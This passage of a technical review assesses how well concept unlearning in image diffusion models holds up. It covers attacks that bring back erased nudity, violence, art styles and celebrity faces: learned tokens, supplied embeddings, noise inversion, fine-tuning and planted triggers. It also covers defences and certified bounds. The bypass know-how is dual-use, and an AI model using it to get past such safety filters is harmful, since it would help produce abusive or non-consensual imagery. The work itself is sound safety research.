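$$S_r(c) = \{x_c + U_c\alpha : \|\alpha\|_2 \le r\}.$$

The columns of $U_c$ are directions related to the concept, and $r$ limits how far one may move along them. They then choose a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}_c$ over this neighbourhood and look for an upper bound, valid with 99% confidence, on

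$$p^* = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c,\,\xi}\left[G'(x,\xi)\text{ shows } c\right].$$

In the experiments, $U_c$ is a single direction taken from a linear classifier trained to separate concept prompts from neutral ones. The experiments move the embeddings of 600 test prompts along this direction, by random distances close to the point where a second text classifier changes its prediction. This gives about 138,000 embeddings per concept, or 230 per prompt. About 12,300 of the trials also generate an image, which an image classifier checks for the concept.

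The certified bound is a sum:

$$B = \hat p_{\text{text}} + \hat p_{\text{image}} + \hat e_1 + \hat e_2 + 0.04.$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of moved embeddings in which the text classifier no longer finds the concept. To be safe, the method counts these as possible failures of unlearning. The share of images that show the concept is $\hat p_{\text{image}}$, the measured error rates of the two classifiers are $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$, and 0.04 allows for the limited number of samples. For violence in SDXL-Turbo without any unlearning, the sum is

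$$0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.04 = 0.737.$$

Violence that the image classifier found accounts for only 15.8 points of the 73.7% bound. A method that removed all of that violence would still have a bound of 57.9% if the other terms stayed the same, so a high bound doesn't necessarily mean that a model leaks.

The set of inputs is also narrower than the word "neighbourhood" implies, since it consists of 600 line segments in a space that, for SDXL-Turbo, has more than 150,000 dimensions. Within that set, the certificate limits an average, because $p^*$ is the probability that a randomly drawn embedding brings the concept back, although Mansi and colleagues write that the bound "holds uniformly over the concept neighbourhood". If 5% of the embeddings always bring the concept back, $p^*$ is 5%, but an attacker who can choose the embedding succeeds every time.

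A worst-case certificate would need a bound on how quickly the model's behaviour can change between tested points. This may be feasible along one line, but at ten test points per dimension, two dimensions need 100 points and three need 1,000, so nobody could cover the whole embedding space this way.

Mansi and colleagues applied the method to CA, ESD, MACE and UCE, which appeared above, and to two other unlearning methods, SSD and CoGFD. SSD weakens the parameters that matter most for the concept, and CoGFD separates the concept's features from those of related concepts. The table covers SD-Turbo. Each cell gives the success rate of the best of three prompt attacks, followed by the certified bound.

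| Method | Artistic styles | Hate, sexual content and violence | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 38.4% / 39.5% | 27.9% / 28.9% | 6.9% / 10.5% |
| ESD | 60.0% / 63.7% | 19.4% / 20.8% | 40.0% / 55.2% |
| MACE | 50.2% / 42.7% | 25.0% / 21.9% | 15.0% / 53.6% |
| SSD | 38.3% / 54.6% | 46.7% / 71.1% | 13.3% / 65.2% |
| UCE | 2.5% / 5.1% | 48.3% / 49.2% | 3.4% / 5.3% |
| CoGFD | 5.4% / 8.2% | 18.9% / 19.5% | 8.6% / 9.5% |

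Across SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, the bound was higher than the success rate of every attack in 32 of 36 cases. The largest gap was for SSD on celebrities, where the best attack succeeded 13.3% of the time and the bound was 65.2%. The researchers conclude that attack tests can seriously understate the remaining risk. That may be true, but part of each gap comes from the allowances for error, not leakage.

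In the other four cases an attack did better than the certified bound, as with MACE on artistic styles. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the embeddings of attack prompts can lie outside the tested segments. Mansi and colleagues note that these prompts have little coherent meaning and call them unrealistic, but an attacker doesn't care whether a prompt is readable, and one who supplies embeddings doesn't need a prompt at all.

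The lowest values in the table are hard to reconcile with the formula. The classifiers for SD-Turbo had accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1%, so their error rates and the sampling allowance add up to $5.8 + 6.9 + 4.0 = 16.7\%$. Five of the bounds are below that. Accuracy may vary by concept, but after the sampling allowance, UCE's 5.1% would leave only 1.1 points for both classifiers' errors, the lost embeddings and the leakage together. The published values may leave out some error terms, in which case they are not the bounds that the theorem guarantees.

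None of the encoder-side methods discussed above is among the six. To certify one, researchers would first have to decide which encoder provides the starting embeddings. With the original encoder, the concept would appear in the same share of images as without unlearning, because the denoiser hasn't changed. With the updated encoder, that share might be much lower. The updated encoder is the right choice when a service accepts only prompts, and the original is the right choice when an attacker can supply embeddings.

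### Does a fixed encoder rule out these attacks?

Schioppa and colleagues write in their discussion of AdvUnlearn that they keep the encoder fixed, "precluding the use of those adversarial attacks". Whether a fixed encoder precludes the attacks depends on who would use them.

If the remark concerns the defender's training, the argument runs as follows:

1. The defender may not change the text encoder.
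2. Adversarial training in the manner of AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder.
3. The defender therefore cannot use it.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise is true only of AdvUnlearn's main version. Zhang and colleagues also trained the U-Net this way, and RECE and STEREO likewise search for attacks without changing the encoder.

If the remark concerns attackers, the argument is different:

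1. No one may change the text encoder.
2. The attacks require a change to the text encoder.
3. Attackers therefore cannot use them.

Here the second premise is false, because the attacks do not change the encoder's weights. Pham and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot change the weights, and their attack still works. The first premise is also false once a user has the model files.

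Schioppa and colleagues probably meant the defender's training. Earlier in the same paragraph, they cite Pham and colleagues for the finding that users with access to text embeddings can bypass unlearning, so they are unlikely to claim a few sentences later that their setting excludes such users. Their limitations section also supports this reading. They say there that they limited the scope of their study to the image decoder, their term for the denoiser, and left out text-inversion attacks, adversarial losses and concept editing aimed at the text encoder.

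### Who controls the encoder in three deployments

Whether an attacker can supply an embedding depends on how the developer makes the model available.

| Deployment | Who chooses the encoder | What the denoiser can receive | Can an encoder update alone protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that accepts only prompts | the company | the company's own embedding of any prompt | yes |
| Service that accepts embeddings | the user | any embedding | no |
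| Released weights | the user | any embedding | no |

The software behind a service may accept embeddings even if the service doesn't. According to Hugging Face's *Text-to-image* documentation, the Stable Diffusion pipeline in the Diffusers library accepts either a prompt or a precomputed embedding, as FLUX.2 does. A company that builds a service on such a pipeline decides which of these inputs its users can supply. For example, a user of the serving tool OneDiffusion asked its developers on GitHub to accept raw embeddings as well as text, as Diffusers does.

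To get the full benefit of an updated encoder, a company has to block other inputs as well. The Stable Diffusion pipeline can load files with learned tokens, which would give users access to $\tau'(\mathcal{V})$. It also accepts starting latents and the image embeddings of an IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets an image guide the generation. These image inputs don't pass through the text encoder, so a service that accepts reference images isn't prompt-only in the table's sense.

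Some companies may want to accept embeddings, because ordinary users have reasons to edit them. *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (Deckers, Peters and Potthast) proposes tools that change a prompt's embedding instead of its words, for instance to optimise a measure of the image's style. A service that supports such tools has to rely on its denoiser, since users can compute the embedding with any encoder. The company could accept only embeddings that it has computed and digitally signed itself, but users could then no longer edit them.

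Some set-ups run the text encoder on a remote server and the denoiser on the user's computer. Sample code from Black Forest Labs does this, as do the instructions in Hugging Face's *flux2-modular*, which reduce the user's requirements to about 8 GB of graphics memory and 64 GB of ordinary memory. The server's operator chooses the encoder, but the user still decides what to pass to the denoiser, so an attacker is in the same position as with the released weights.

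When a model's weights are released, the text encoder is usually a separate set of files. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B* repository, it has its own 8.05 GB folder. ComfyUI, a program for assembling image pipelines from parts, lets users run FLUX.2's Mistral encoder as a component "with full control over every parameter".

A user can therefore put the original encoder back as easily as Farashah and colleagues put TEA's encoders into FLUX.1-dev. Their threat model covers attackers who act only through the model's inputs and excludes those who modify weights. They don't specify whether a finished embedding counts as an input, but Proposition 1 starts from prompts.

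## Does the denoiser still hold the concept

After encoder-side unlearning, the denoiser can still draw the concept. Several research groups suspect this is often also true after denoiser-side unlearning. In their view, most methods cut the link between certain words and certain images, but the model keeps whatever it needs to draw the concept. To show this, they recover concepts without the words that name them, and more recently without any text at all.

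### Unlearning as an input filter

Pham and colleagues attacked seven methods from the first nine months of 2023. Five change the denoiser's weights: ESD, UCE, CA, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the attention from the image to the concept's words. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer sampling away from the concept without changing any weights.

All seven methods worked when the prompt named the concept, but most of the concepts came back with learned tokens. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 13.7% of images before the attack and 68.8% after it, compared with 77.9% for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. The paper describes these averages as covering all the methods, but they match the average of only four. In a separate study, 50 people rated how well a picture matched an artist's real work on a five-point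 scale. The attack raised the average rating for erased styles from 1.31 to 3.85.

From this the researchers infer that unlearning acts as a kind of input filter. If $y$ is a text input and $x$ an image of the concept, the methods lower $P_\theta(x \mid y)$ only for the inputs used in training and others close to them. What a defender would like to lower is the overall probability of the image,

$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P_\theta(x \mid y),$$

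which nobody can calculate in practice. Even a low value would not be enough against an attacker, because an input that people almost never type adds next to nothing to the sum, however reliably it produces the concept.

The learned tokens support the filter explanation. Tokens found on an unlearned model also produced the concept in the original model, so the attack had found a route to the concept that seems to predate unlearning and that unlearning did not block.

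The attack seems to rely on what the model learned in training rather than teach it something new, even though the attacker supplies example images. Pham and colleagues tested this by training two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one with a digit left out, and trying to learn a token for that digit in both. The attack worked much worse on the model that had never been trained on the digit. It also worked much worse in Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably missing from the training data.

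However, the paper's claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is too strong. After Selective Amnesia had removed nudity, the attack raised the average count of detected body parts only from 2.5 to 5, compared with 12.5 to 253 for CA. Selective Amnesia also damaged unrelated images, so it may have resisted the attack partly by making the model worse at generating images in general.

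### What later defences changed

Pham and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a remedy, and RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO all include a search for attacks. *TINA* ran the learned-token attack on these newer methods too. For nudity, the attack succeeded in 74.7% of attempts against ESD, 66.9% against RECE and 16.9% against STEREO. It succeeded in only 2.8% of attempts against SalUn, which has no adversarial search.

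AdvUnlearn did worst, at 76.8%. Zhang and colleagues had measured 39.44% for their own encoder with an attack of the same name, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

Some low recovery rates are weak evidence that the defence worked. Learned tokens recovered Van Gogh's style in only 8% of attempts against ESD, but many of the images were portraits of Van Gogh himself. The token had encoded the painter's face instead of his brushwork, and the style classifier counted those portraits as failures.

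Learned tokens still pass through the text encoder and the cross-attention layers, where STEREO's training can block them. A model that resists these tokens may therefore only be better at blocking them, while its denoiser can still generate the concept. To test for this, researchers needed a method that does not rely on text input.

### Prompts, learned tokens and inverted noise

The starting noise offers such a way. Some samplers add no randomness of their own, so for a given prompt, each starting noise leads to exactly one image. A process called inversion works in the other direction, estimating which starting noise would lead to a given image. Image-editing software uses it to modify existing pictures.

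*M-ErasureBench* compares all three kinds of input on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers removed each of ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with ESD, UCE and Receler, all of which change only the denoiser. They then used an object detector to measure how often the concept reappeared, which the paper calls the concept reproduction rate. Attackers prepare the token or the noise on the unlearned model in the white-box setting and on the public original model in the black-box setting.

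| Input | Access | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned token | black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned token | white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted noise, empty prompt | black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted noise, empty prompt | white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
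| Inverted noise, concept named | white-box | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |

Without unlearning, the model produces the concept from plain prompts 96.1% of the time. Receler, the only one of the three methods with adversarial training, resists prompts well and learned tokens partly. With inverted noise and an empty prompt, it does no better than the other two.

The last two rows are consistent with unlearning acting as a filter. Naming the concept in the prompt makes the attack on ESD and Receler much less successful than leaving the prompt empty, because the word activates the unlearning. This is unsurprising for ESD, because its loss function trains the model only on the phrase that names the concept and does not train it to change its output for an empty prompt.

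UCE scores almost the same with noise prepared on the original model (95.2%) as with noise prepared on the unlearned one (94.9%). The two models probably behave nearly identically when the prompt is empty, because UCE has little effect on embeddings that barely overlap with the erased phrase.

An attacker does not need to know the exact base model either. Noise prepared on Stable Diffusion 1.5 brought the concept back in 78–90% of cases. For ESD and Receler, it did so more often than noise from the unmodified version 1.4.

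The benchmark includes no encoder-side method, and it has no control like Pham and colleagues' missing digit.

### IRECE: replacing part of the image with noise

The same paper proposes a defence called IRECE, which acts during generation and changes no weights. It uses the fact that cross-attention maps show which parts of an image a word refers to. About a fifth of the way through sampling, IRECE adds up the maps for the concept's name across all layers and marks the locations where the total exceeds a threshold. If the mask $m$ is 1 at those locations and 0 elsewhere, the latent becomes

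$$z_t \leftarrow (1-m)\odot z_t + m\odot\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is fresh random noise. Sampling then continues as usual. The marked region loses the information the attacker had put there, and the model fills it with something that fits the surroundings.

In the hardest setting, IRECE lowered the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE. These are large improvements, but cars still appeared in 82% of the images generated with UCE. The timing and the threshold both involve trade-offs. Acting too early disrupts the whole composition, while acting too late leaves visible seams and traces of the concept. A low threshold also removes neighbouring objects.

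IRECE has to recognise the concept to remove it, so it relies on knowledge that unlearning was supposed to erase. In the main text, the attention maps come from the original model, so the operator would have to keep a copy that can still generate the concept. In the appendix's white-box tests, they come from the unlearned model, which works only if that model still connects the word with the right part of the image.

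IRECE also suits only some concepts. An airplane occupies one part of a picture, but a painting style covers all of it, so IRECE would have to replace nearly everything. The attackers in these tests did not adapt their noise to IRECE, so the rates likely overstate how well it defends.

### How likely is the noise?

An image generated from carefully chosen starting noise may never appear in ordinary use. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues therefore also ask whether the noise is likely. They argue that if a model has forgotten churches, no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of one.

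They tested nine methods on up to six concepts each. All but AdvUnlearn leave the text encoder unchanged. Every method failed the test. For each image of an erased concept, the researchers found a starting noise that reproduced it well. They then measured how far these noises were from typical random noise and divided that by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means the erased images are no less likely than the photographs, and a successful erasure should give a high ratio. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many ratios were close to those of the model without unlearning.

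"Likely" has a narrow meaning here. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has $D = 4\times64\times64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The negative log-likelihood of a particular noise $z$ is then

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\|z\|_2^2,$$

and it depends only on the length of $z$. A noise vector with an obvious pattern in it counts as perfectly likely if it has the right length.

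Random noise has an average value of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 91. In the paper's example of a model that had unlearned nudity, the recovered noises averaged 24,400 to 24,900 for both erased images and ordinary photographs. These values are more than ten standard deviations above the average for random noise, so random sampling would practically never produce such noises. The similar results for both kinds of image support the claim that erased images are about as accessible to inversion as other images, but they don't show that users would come across erased images by chance.

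The researchers also started the search from unrelated photographs and reached at least ten clearly different noises for the same erased image. A defender who blocked one would still face the others. These experiments are not fully text-free, though, because the main inversion method uses each image's caption as a prompt.

### Leaving the prompt empty

*TINA* replaces the caption with an empty prompt. This makes ordinary inversion inaccurate because small errors build up from step to step. *TINA* corrects these errors, and the resulting noise makes the unlearned model reproduce the target image more faithfully. All the target images come from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the table, the prompt attack is UnlearnDiffAtk, and dashes mark untested combinations.

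| Method | Part changed | Nudity, prompt attack | Nudity, text-free | Van Gogh, prompt attack | Van Gogh, text-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | denoiser | 76.1% | 82.4% | 32% | 70% |
| MACE | denoiser | 81.7% | 93.0% | 56% | 72% |
| RECE | denoiser | 63.4% | 80.3% | 64% | 74% |
| SalUn | denoiser | 13.4% | 71.1% | – | – |
| STEREO | denoiser | 25.4% | 81.0% | 0% | 44% |
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 23.2% | 78.9% | 2% | 70% |

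The methods' results differ widely under the prompt attack and much less in the text-free test. The paper presents this as proof that current methods hide concepts without removing the visual knowledge behind them.

AdvUnlearn's result was almost inevitable, because it keeps the original denoiser and its new text encoder has almost no effect when the prompt is empty. Its row is more useful as a reference point, since it gives roughly the score of a denoiser that can certainly still draw the concept. For nudity, ESD, MACE, RECE and STEREO all score slightly higher, so by this measure, hundreds or thousands of training steps on the denoiser removed no more of the concept than leaving it unchanged.

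Only STEREO applied to Van Gogh's style stands out. In the failed attempts, the painting's composition returned but its brushwork and colours did not. The researchers suggest that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style, and that styles are easier to disrupt than objects because styles are spread more thinly across the weights.

### An untrained network also passes

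The same group found a serious problem with its own test. *TINA+* (August 2026) applied inversion to a denoiser with random weights, which has learned nothing about any image. The denoiser still reproduced the targets, often well enough for a classifier to recognise the concept.

| Test on the untrained denoiser | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion, empty prompt | 48% | 86% |
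| *TINA* | 60% | 88% |
| *TINA* with a different starting point | 28% | 60% |
| *TINA+* | 0% | 0% |

A denoiser that always predicts zero noise is an extreme example of how this can happen. Each sampling step only multiplies the latent by a fixed number, so the whole process turns $z_T$ into $z_T/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. If the "noise" $z_T$ is a faint copy of a picture, the output is that picture, and all the information in it came from the input rather than the denoiser.

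Starting noise can store a picture in detail because it contains exactly as many numbers as the latent image. A single learned token in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers, so it can store far less detail, and the same token has to work with many different random noises. For these reasons, and because of the missing-digit control, the learned-token results are better evidence of retained knowledge than the early text-free results.

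The finding also weakens the evidence from *M-ErasureBench*. Its highest reproduction rates come from standard inversion with an empty prompt, the first row in the table above. Those rates show that someone can get an airplane out of the unlearned model this way, but not that the model still holds the concept of an airplane.

To exclude such false positives, *TINA+* checks the length of the latent along the way. During normal diffusion, a noisy version of the image $z_0$ has an expected squared length of

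$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|z_t\|_2^2\right] = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|_2^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D.$$

As $t$ grows, the expected squared length of the latent approaches $D$, the value for pure noise. In the zero-noise example, the squared length instead shrinks to $\bar\alpha_T\|z_0\|_2^2$, which is close to zero. It shrinks similarly with the untrained network. *TINA+* penalises any latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. It also skips the earliest part of the inversion, where tiny errors have a large effect. With both changes, the untrained network no longer produced any recognisable results in 50 attempts for either concept.

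On the trained model, by contrast, the penalty rarely applies because the latents already have roughly the right length. That is a good sign for the earlier results on real models.

### Results with the control in place

The text-free test still succeeds against unlearned models when the constraint applies. The object column combines churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, with 50 images of each.

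| Method | Part changed | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 92.4% | 68% | 85.0% |
| ESD | denoiser | 86.4% | 60% | 78.0% |
| STEREO | denoiser | 97.5% | 46% | 72.5% |

The nudity rates are higher than in the first paper, even though the test is stricter. The two papers probably used different images, since the percentages are consistent with 142 attempts in the first and 118 in the second.

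Compared again with AdvUnlearn, STEREO lowers the success rate by 12.5 points for objects and 22 points for Van Gogh's style. Both differences are larger than chance alone would usually produce. Training the denoiser can therefore weaken its ability to draw a concept without text, but in these experiments it was far from eliminating that ability, and it didn't help at all for nudity.

A lower score could also reflect general damage to the model. SalUn had the lowest nudity score of the eight methods tested, 73.7%, and in Mansi and colleagues' comparison it also badly damaged image quality. A tester could separate the two explanations by running the same inversion on unrelated images, as Rusanovsky and colleagues did with ordinary photographs.

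The effect also appears in PixArt, which has a transformer denoiser instead of a U-Net. After ESD was used to remove parachutes from the model, ordinary prompts never produced one, but *TINA+* recovered one in 42 of 50 attempts.

### What the control leaves open

The constraint rules out one trivial explanation, but the noise could still carry much of the picture, because a vector of the right length can contain a pattern. Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood measure has the same limitation.

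A well-trained model that has never seen the concept would also be a more relevant comparison than an untrained network, which is easy to exclude. Such a model has learned about edges, skin, fabric and faces in general, and this may be enough to reproduce a particular photograph once the noise supplies the details. After STEREO had erased three celebrities, five prompt attacks failed every time, but *TINA+* brought back Taylor Swift in 94% of attempts, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. The model may have retained what it learned about these people, or only what it learned about faces, with the individual features coming from the attacker's image.

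Rusanovsky and colleagues ran a related test on a photograph of a church that they had cut into small squares and shuffled. Inversion reproduced the shuffled picture poorly, which suggests that the method can't reproduce every image. But they tested only one image, and a shuffled photograph is much further from the training data than a photograph of an unfamiliar person.

As further evidence, *TINA+* reports that the recovered noises for four erased objects look alike but produce clearly different activity inside the denoiser, with a separate cluster for each object. One would expect such clusters if the model still recognised the objects, but also if the denoiser were simply processing four visually different groups of pictures.

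Repeating Pham and colleagues' digit experiment with *TINA+* could settle much of this. Testing a model trained without one digit would show how high the text-free success rate can be when the model has no knowledge of the concept. Researchers could compare unlearned models with that rate instead of with zero.

### When nobody chooses the noise

Some evidence of incomplete unlearning does not require inversion. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt the same and generate images from ordinary random noise. Nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images from unlearned models still showed the erased concept. For prompts that had seemed safe with the benchmark's fixed noise, the concept reappeared in up to 55% of images generated from new random noise, depending on the method.

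The noise comes from the usual distribution and does not encode an image, so the objection to inversion does not apply. These tests use prompts, so they don't measure what the denoiser can do without text. But they show that a defence can fail when a user simply generates another image.

The researchers blame the way unlearning methods train. Most random noises don't produce the concept even before unlearning is complete, so many training steps go to cases that are already safe. Their remedy has a classifier estimate the probability $A_i$ that the image from noise $i$ shows the concept, and weights the loss for that noise by

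$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j}.$$

If four noises get the values 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, their weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so nearly all of the training goes to the first noise, where unlearning still fails. Adding this to four existing methods reduced the rate at which nudity returned under new noise by 67.2% on average.

### What the tests mean for each encoder choice

A high success rate in a text-free test contradicts the claim that the model no longer contains the concept, and a developer who releases a model defended with AdvUnlearn or TEA should not make that claim. The result does not count against either method as a defence against prompts.

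The tests are more informative for denoiser-side methods, which could in principle pass, although none tested so far has come close to passing. This is partly because most of them are trained only to change what the model does when it receives certain text. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe an exception called ACE, which also constrains the denoiser's prediction without a prompt, so that erased concepts don't return during image editing. Only a defender who may change the denoiser has this option. *TINA* and *TINA+* do not test ACE.

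How much these results matter depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who can only type prompts cannot supply a starting noise. Many services let users choose a seed, but a seed only selects one of the ordinary random noises. For services that limit users to prompts and seeds, the results on random noise are more relevant than those on inversion, and the company should test each prompt with many seeds.

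Someone who can put the original encoder back doesn't need inversion either. Inversion is more useful against a released model with a denoiser-side defence as strong as STEREO, where prompts and learned tokens mostly fail. Even there, the attacker has to start with an image of the concept and gets back a near copy of it. That is little use to someone who wants new images, but it may be a sign that the concept would return quickly with further training.

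The most realistic risk is probably image editing. A user could upload a photograph of a real person, and the service would invert it and edit it according to a new prompt. The attacker wants the model to preserve the person's face, and the text encoder never receives a name to suppress. An updated encoder therefore offers little protection unless the prompt itself contains the harmful part of the edit, such as a request to remove someone's clothes. *M-ErasureBench* comes closest to testing this. With the word "image" as the prompt and noise prepared on the unlearned model, the erased object survived in 71–77% of cases. But it tests only everyday objects, and neither it nor *TINA+* measures whether an attacker can turn an inverted photograph into a new harmful picture.

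## What happens when the weights are trained again or tampered with

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Some people do this to recover an erased concept. Many more do it for harmless reasons, such as teaching the model a new product or drawing style, and may bring the concept back by accident. Tampering can also happen before unlearning. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2025) tested five unlearning methods and found that a trigger planted beforehand in the text encoder or the denoiser can still produce the concept after unlearning.

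### Deliberate relearning

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, removed ten kinds of objects and five painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then tried to restore them in two ways. The first, which they call ESD-Attack, trains the denoiser's attention layers for about 200 steps with a reversed version of the ESD loss. The second trains for 500 steps with DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a model a new subject from a few example images. In timed runs on one object, each took at most seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

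For the objects, they used an image classifier to measure how often each one appeared. The table gives the averages.

| Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

DreamBooth did not always help. UCE had left golf balls in 68.5% of images, and after DreamBooth training the rate was only 15%.

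The results for styles are harder to interpret. Liu and Zhang measured the CLIP similarity between each image and a description of the style. For models unlearned with ESD, the average rose from 0.093 to 0.217 after ESD-Attack, almost the original 0.219. After DreamBooth, the average was 0.666, and the score for Caravaggio was 0.971. The DreamBooth scores are implausibly high for image-text similarity, since the unmodified model scores only about 0.31 on ordinary captions.

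Liu and Zhang conclude that unlearning leaves concepts dormant in the model. Their experiments show that relearning takes little training, but they are weaker evidence of dormancy. DreamBooth can teach a model a subject it has never seen, so some of the recovered objects may come from the example images. To distinguish recovery from new learning, they would have had to train a model that never knew the object and compare how quickly it and the unlearned model learned it.

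ESD-Attack trains the denoiser toward a target built from noise predictions for the concept, but the paper is unclear about whether the unlearned model or the original one supplies them. If the unlearned model did, the attack should fail against ESD. ESD trains the model's prediction to point away from the concept, so amplifying that prediction would strengthen the erasure. But the success rate returned to within four points of the original model's for nine of the ten objects. The original model therefore probably supplied the predictions, in which case the attack copied the concept back from outside the unlearned model.

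### When the training images are harmless

If a concept returns after training on images that don't contain it, the model cannot have learned it from those images. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of return, which they call concept resurgence. They applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of them encoder-side. Two of the seven have not come up earlier in this report. SDD trains the denoiser to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and SHS retrains the parameters with the most influence on the concept.

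The researchers then trained each model on random images from the same general domain. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of images that showed the erased concept before and after this training. The three objects are cars, ships and birds, and the unsafe content covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

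| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
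| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The most striking result is for EraseDiff, which had almost completely stopped the model from drawing cars, ships and birds. Training on other objects brought them back in nearly every image. The small changes after further training for SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe content mean little, because these methods had barely removed that content in the first place.

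UCE was otherwise very stable, and MACE was more stable than the remaining five. Both use closed-form edits to the cross-attention matrices, though MACE also trains the model.

UCE was less stable in another experiment. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed nudity from the same base model and then trained it for 300 steps on pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. With UCE, the share of images with nudity rose from 16.9% to 26.8%. With SDD it rose from 1.4% to 18.3%, and with RECE only from 4.9% to 7.8%. These increases are much smaller than most of the increases for celebrities, perhaps because the training pictures have less in common with nudity than celebrities' faces have with each other.

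A mathematical analysis by Suriyakumar and colleagues supports this explanation. They study a simplified linear diffusion model, in which they can prove what further training does. Let $u$ be a direction in the space of weights that unlearning changed in order to remove the concept, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the new images. In simplified form, a training step of size $\tau$ moves the weights along $u$ by

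$$-\tau\,u^{\top}g.$$

In this analysis, some of the erased concept returns unless the two directions are perpendicular. For example, training on new faces may restore features that are also needed to generate the erased faces.

How far training moves the weights also depends on the loss's curvature. If the gradient along a direction is $g_u$ and the curvature is $k$, the weights move by roughly $g_u/k$ before the loss stops improving. A gradient of 0.01 with a curvature of 0.01 therefore moves them as far as a gradient of 1 with a curvature of 1. Even a small overlap can bring back much of the concept if the loss has little curvature in that direction.

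The proof explains why a developer cannot rely on the new images looking unrelated to the erased concept. It doesn't show that every erased concept will return, because real denoisers are not linear.

Users may encounter an erased concept without asking for it. After the researchers erased cars from a model and trained it further, some prompts for an airplane produced a car. They saw such errors with ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE on at least one of two object tasks, even though UCE was stable on direct requests for erased concepts.

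### Meta-unlearning: preparing for the attack

Gao and colleagues propose a defence against further training. While unlearning the concept, the defender repeatedly simulates an attacker's next training step and adjusts the weights so that the step will help the attacker little. The adjustment is also meant to make that step damage related abilities that the attacker needs.

Let $\mathcal{D}_f$ be a set of images of the concept, $\mathcal{D}_r$ a set of images of things to keep, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}$ the ordinary denoising loss. An attacker who takes one step of size $\tau$ changes the weights to

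$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f).$$

The defender minimises the usual unlearning loss together with a second objective, which depends on the weights after this simulated step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{meta}}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}(\theta^{+};\mathcal{D}_f) - \zeta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}(\theta^{+};\mathcal{D}_r) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r)\right].$$

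The first term keeps the model bad at generating the concept even after the attacker's step. The second term, weighted by $\zeta$, favors weights for which that step makes the model worse at everything else.

Write $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the denoising loss on the two sets. For a small step, the objective is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{meta}} \approx -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f) + \tau\|g_f\|_2^2 + \tau\zeta\,g_f^{\top}g_r.$$

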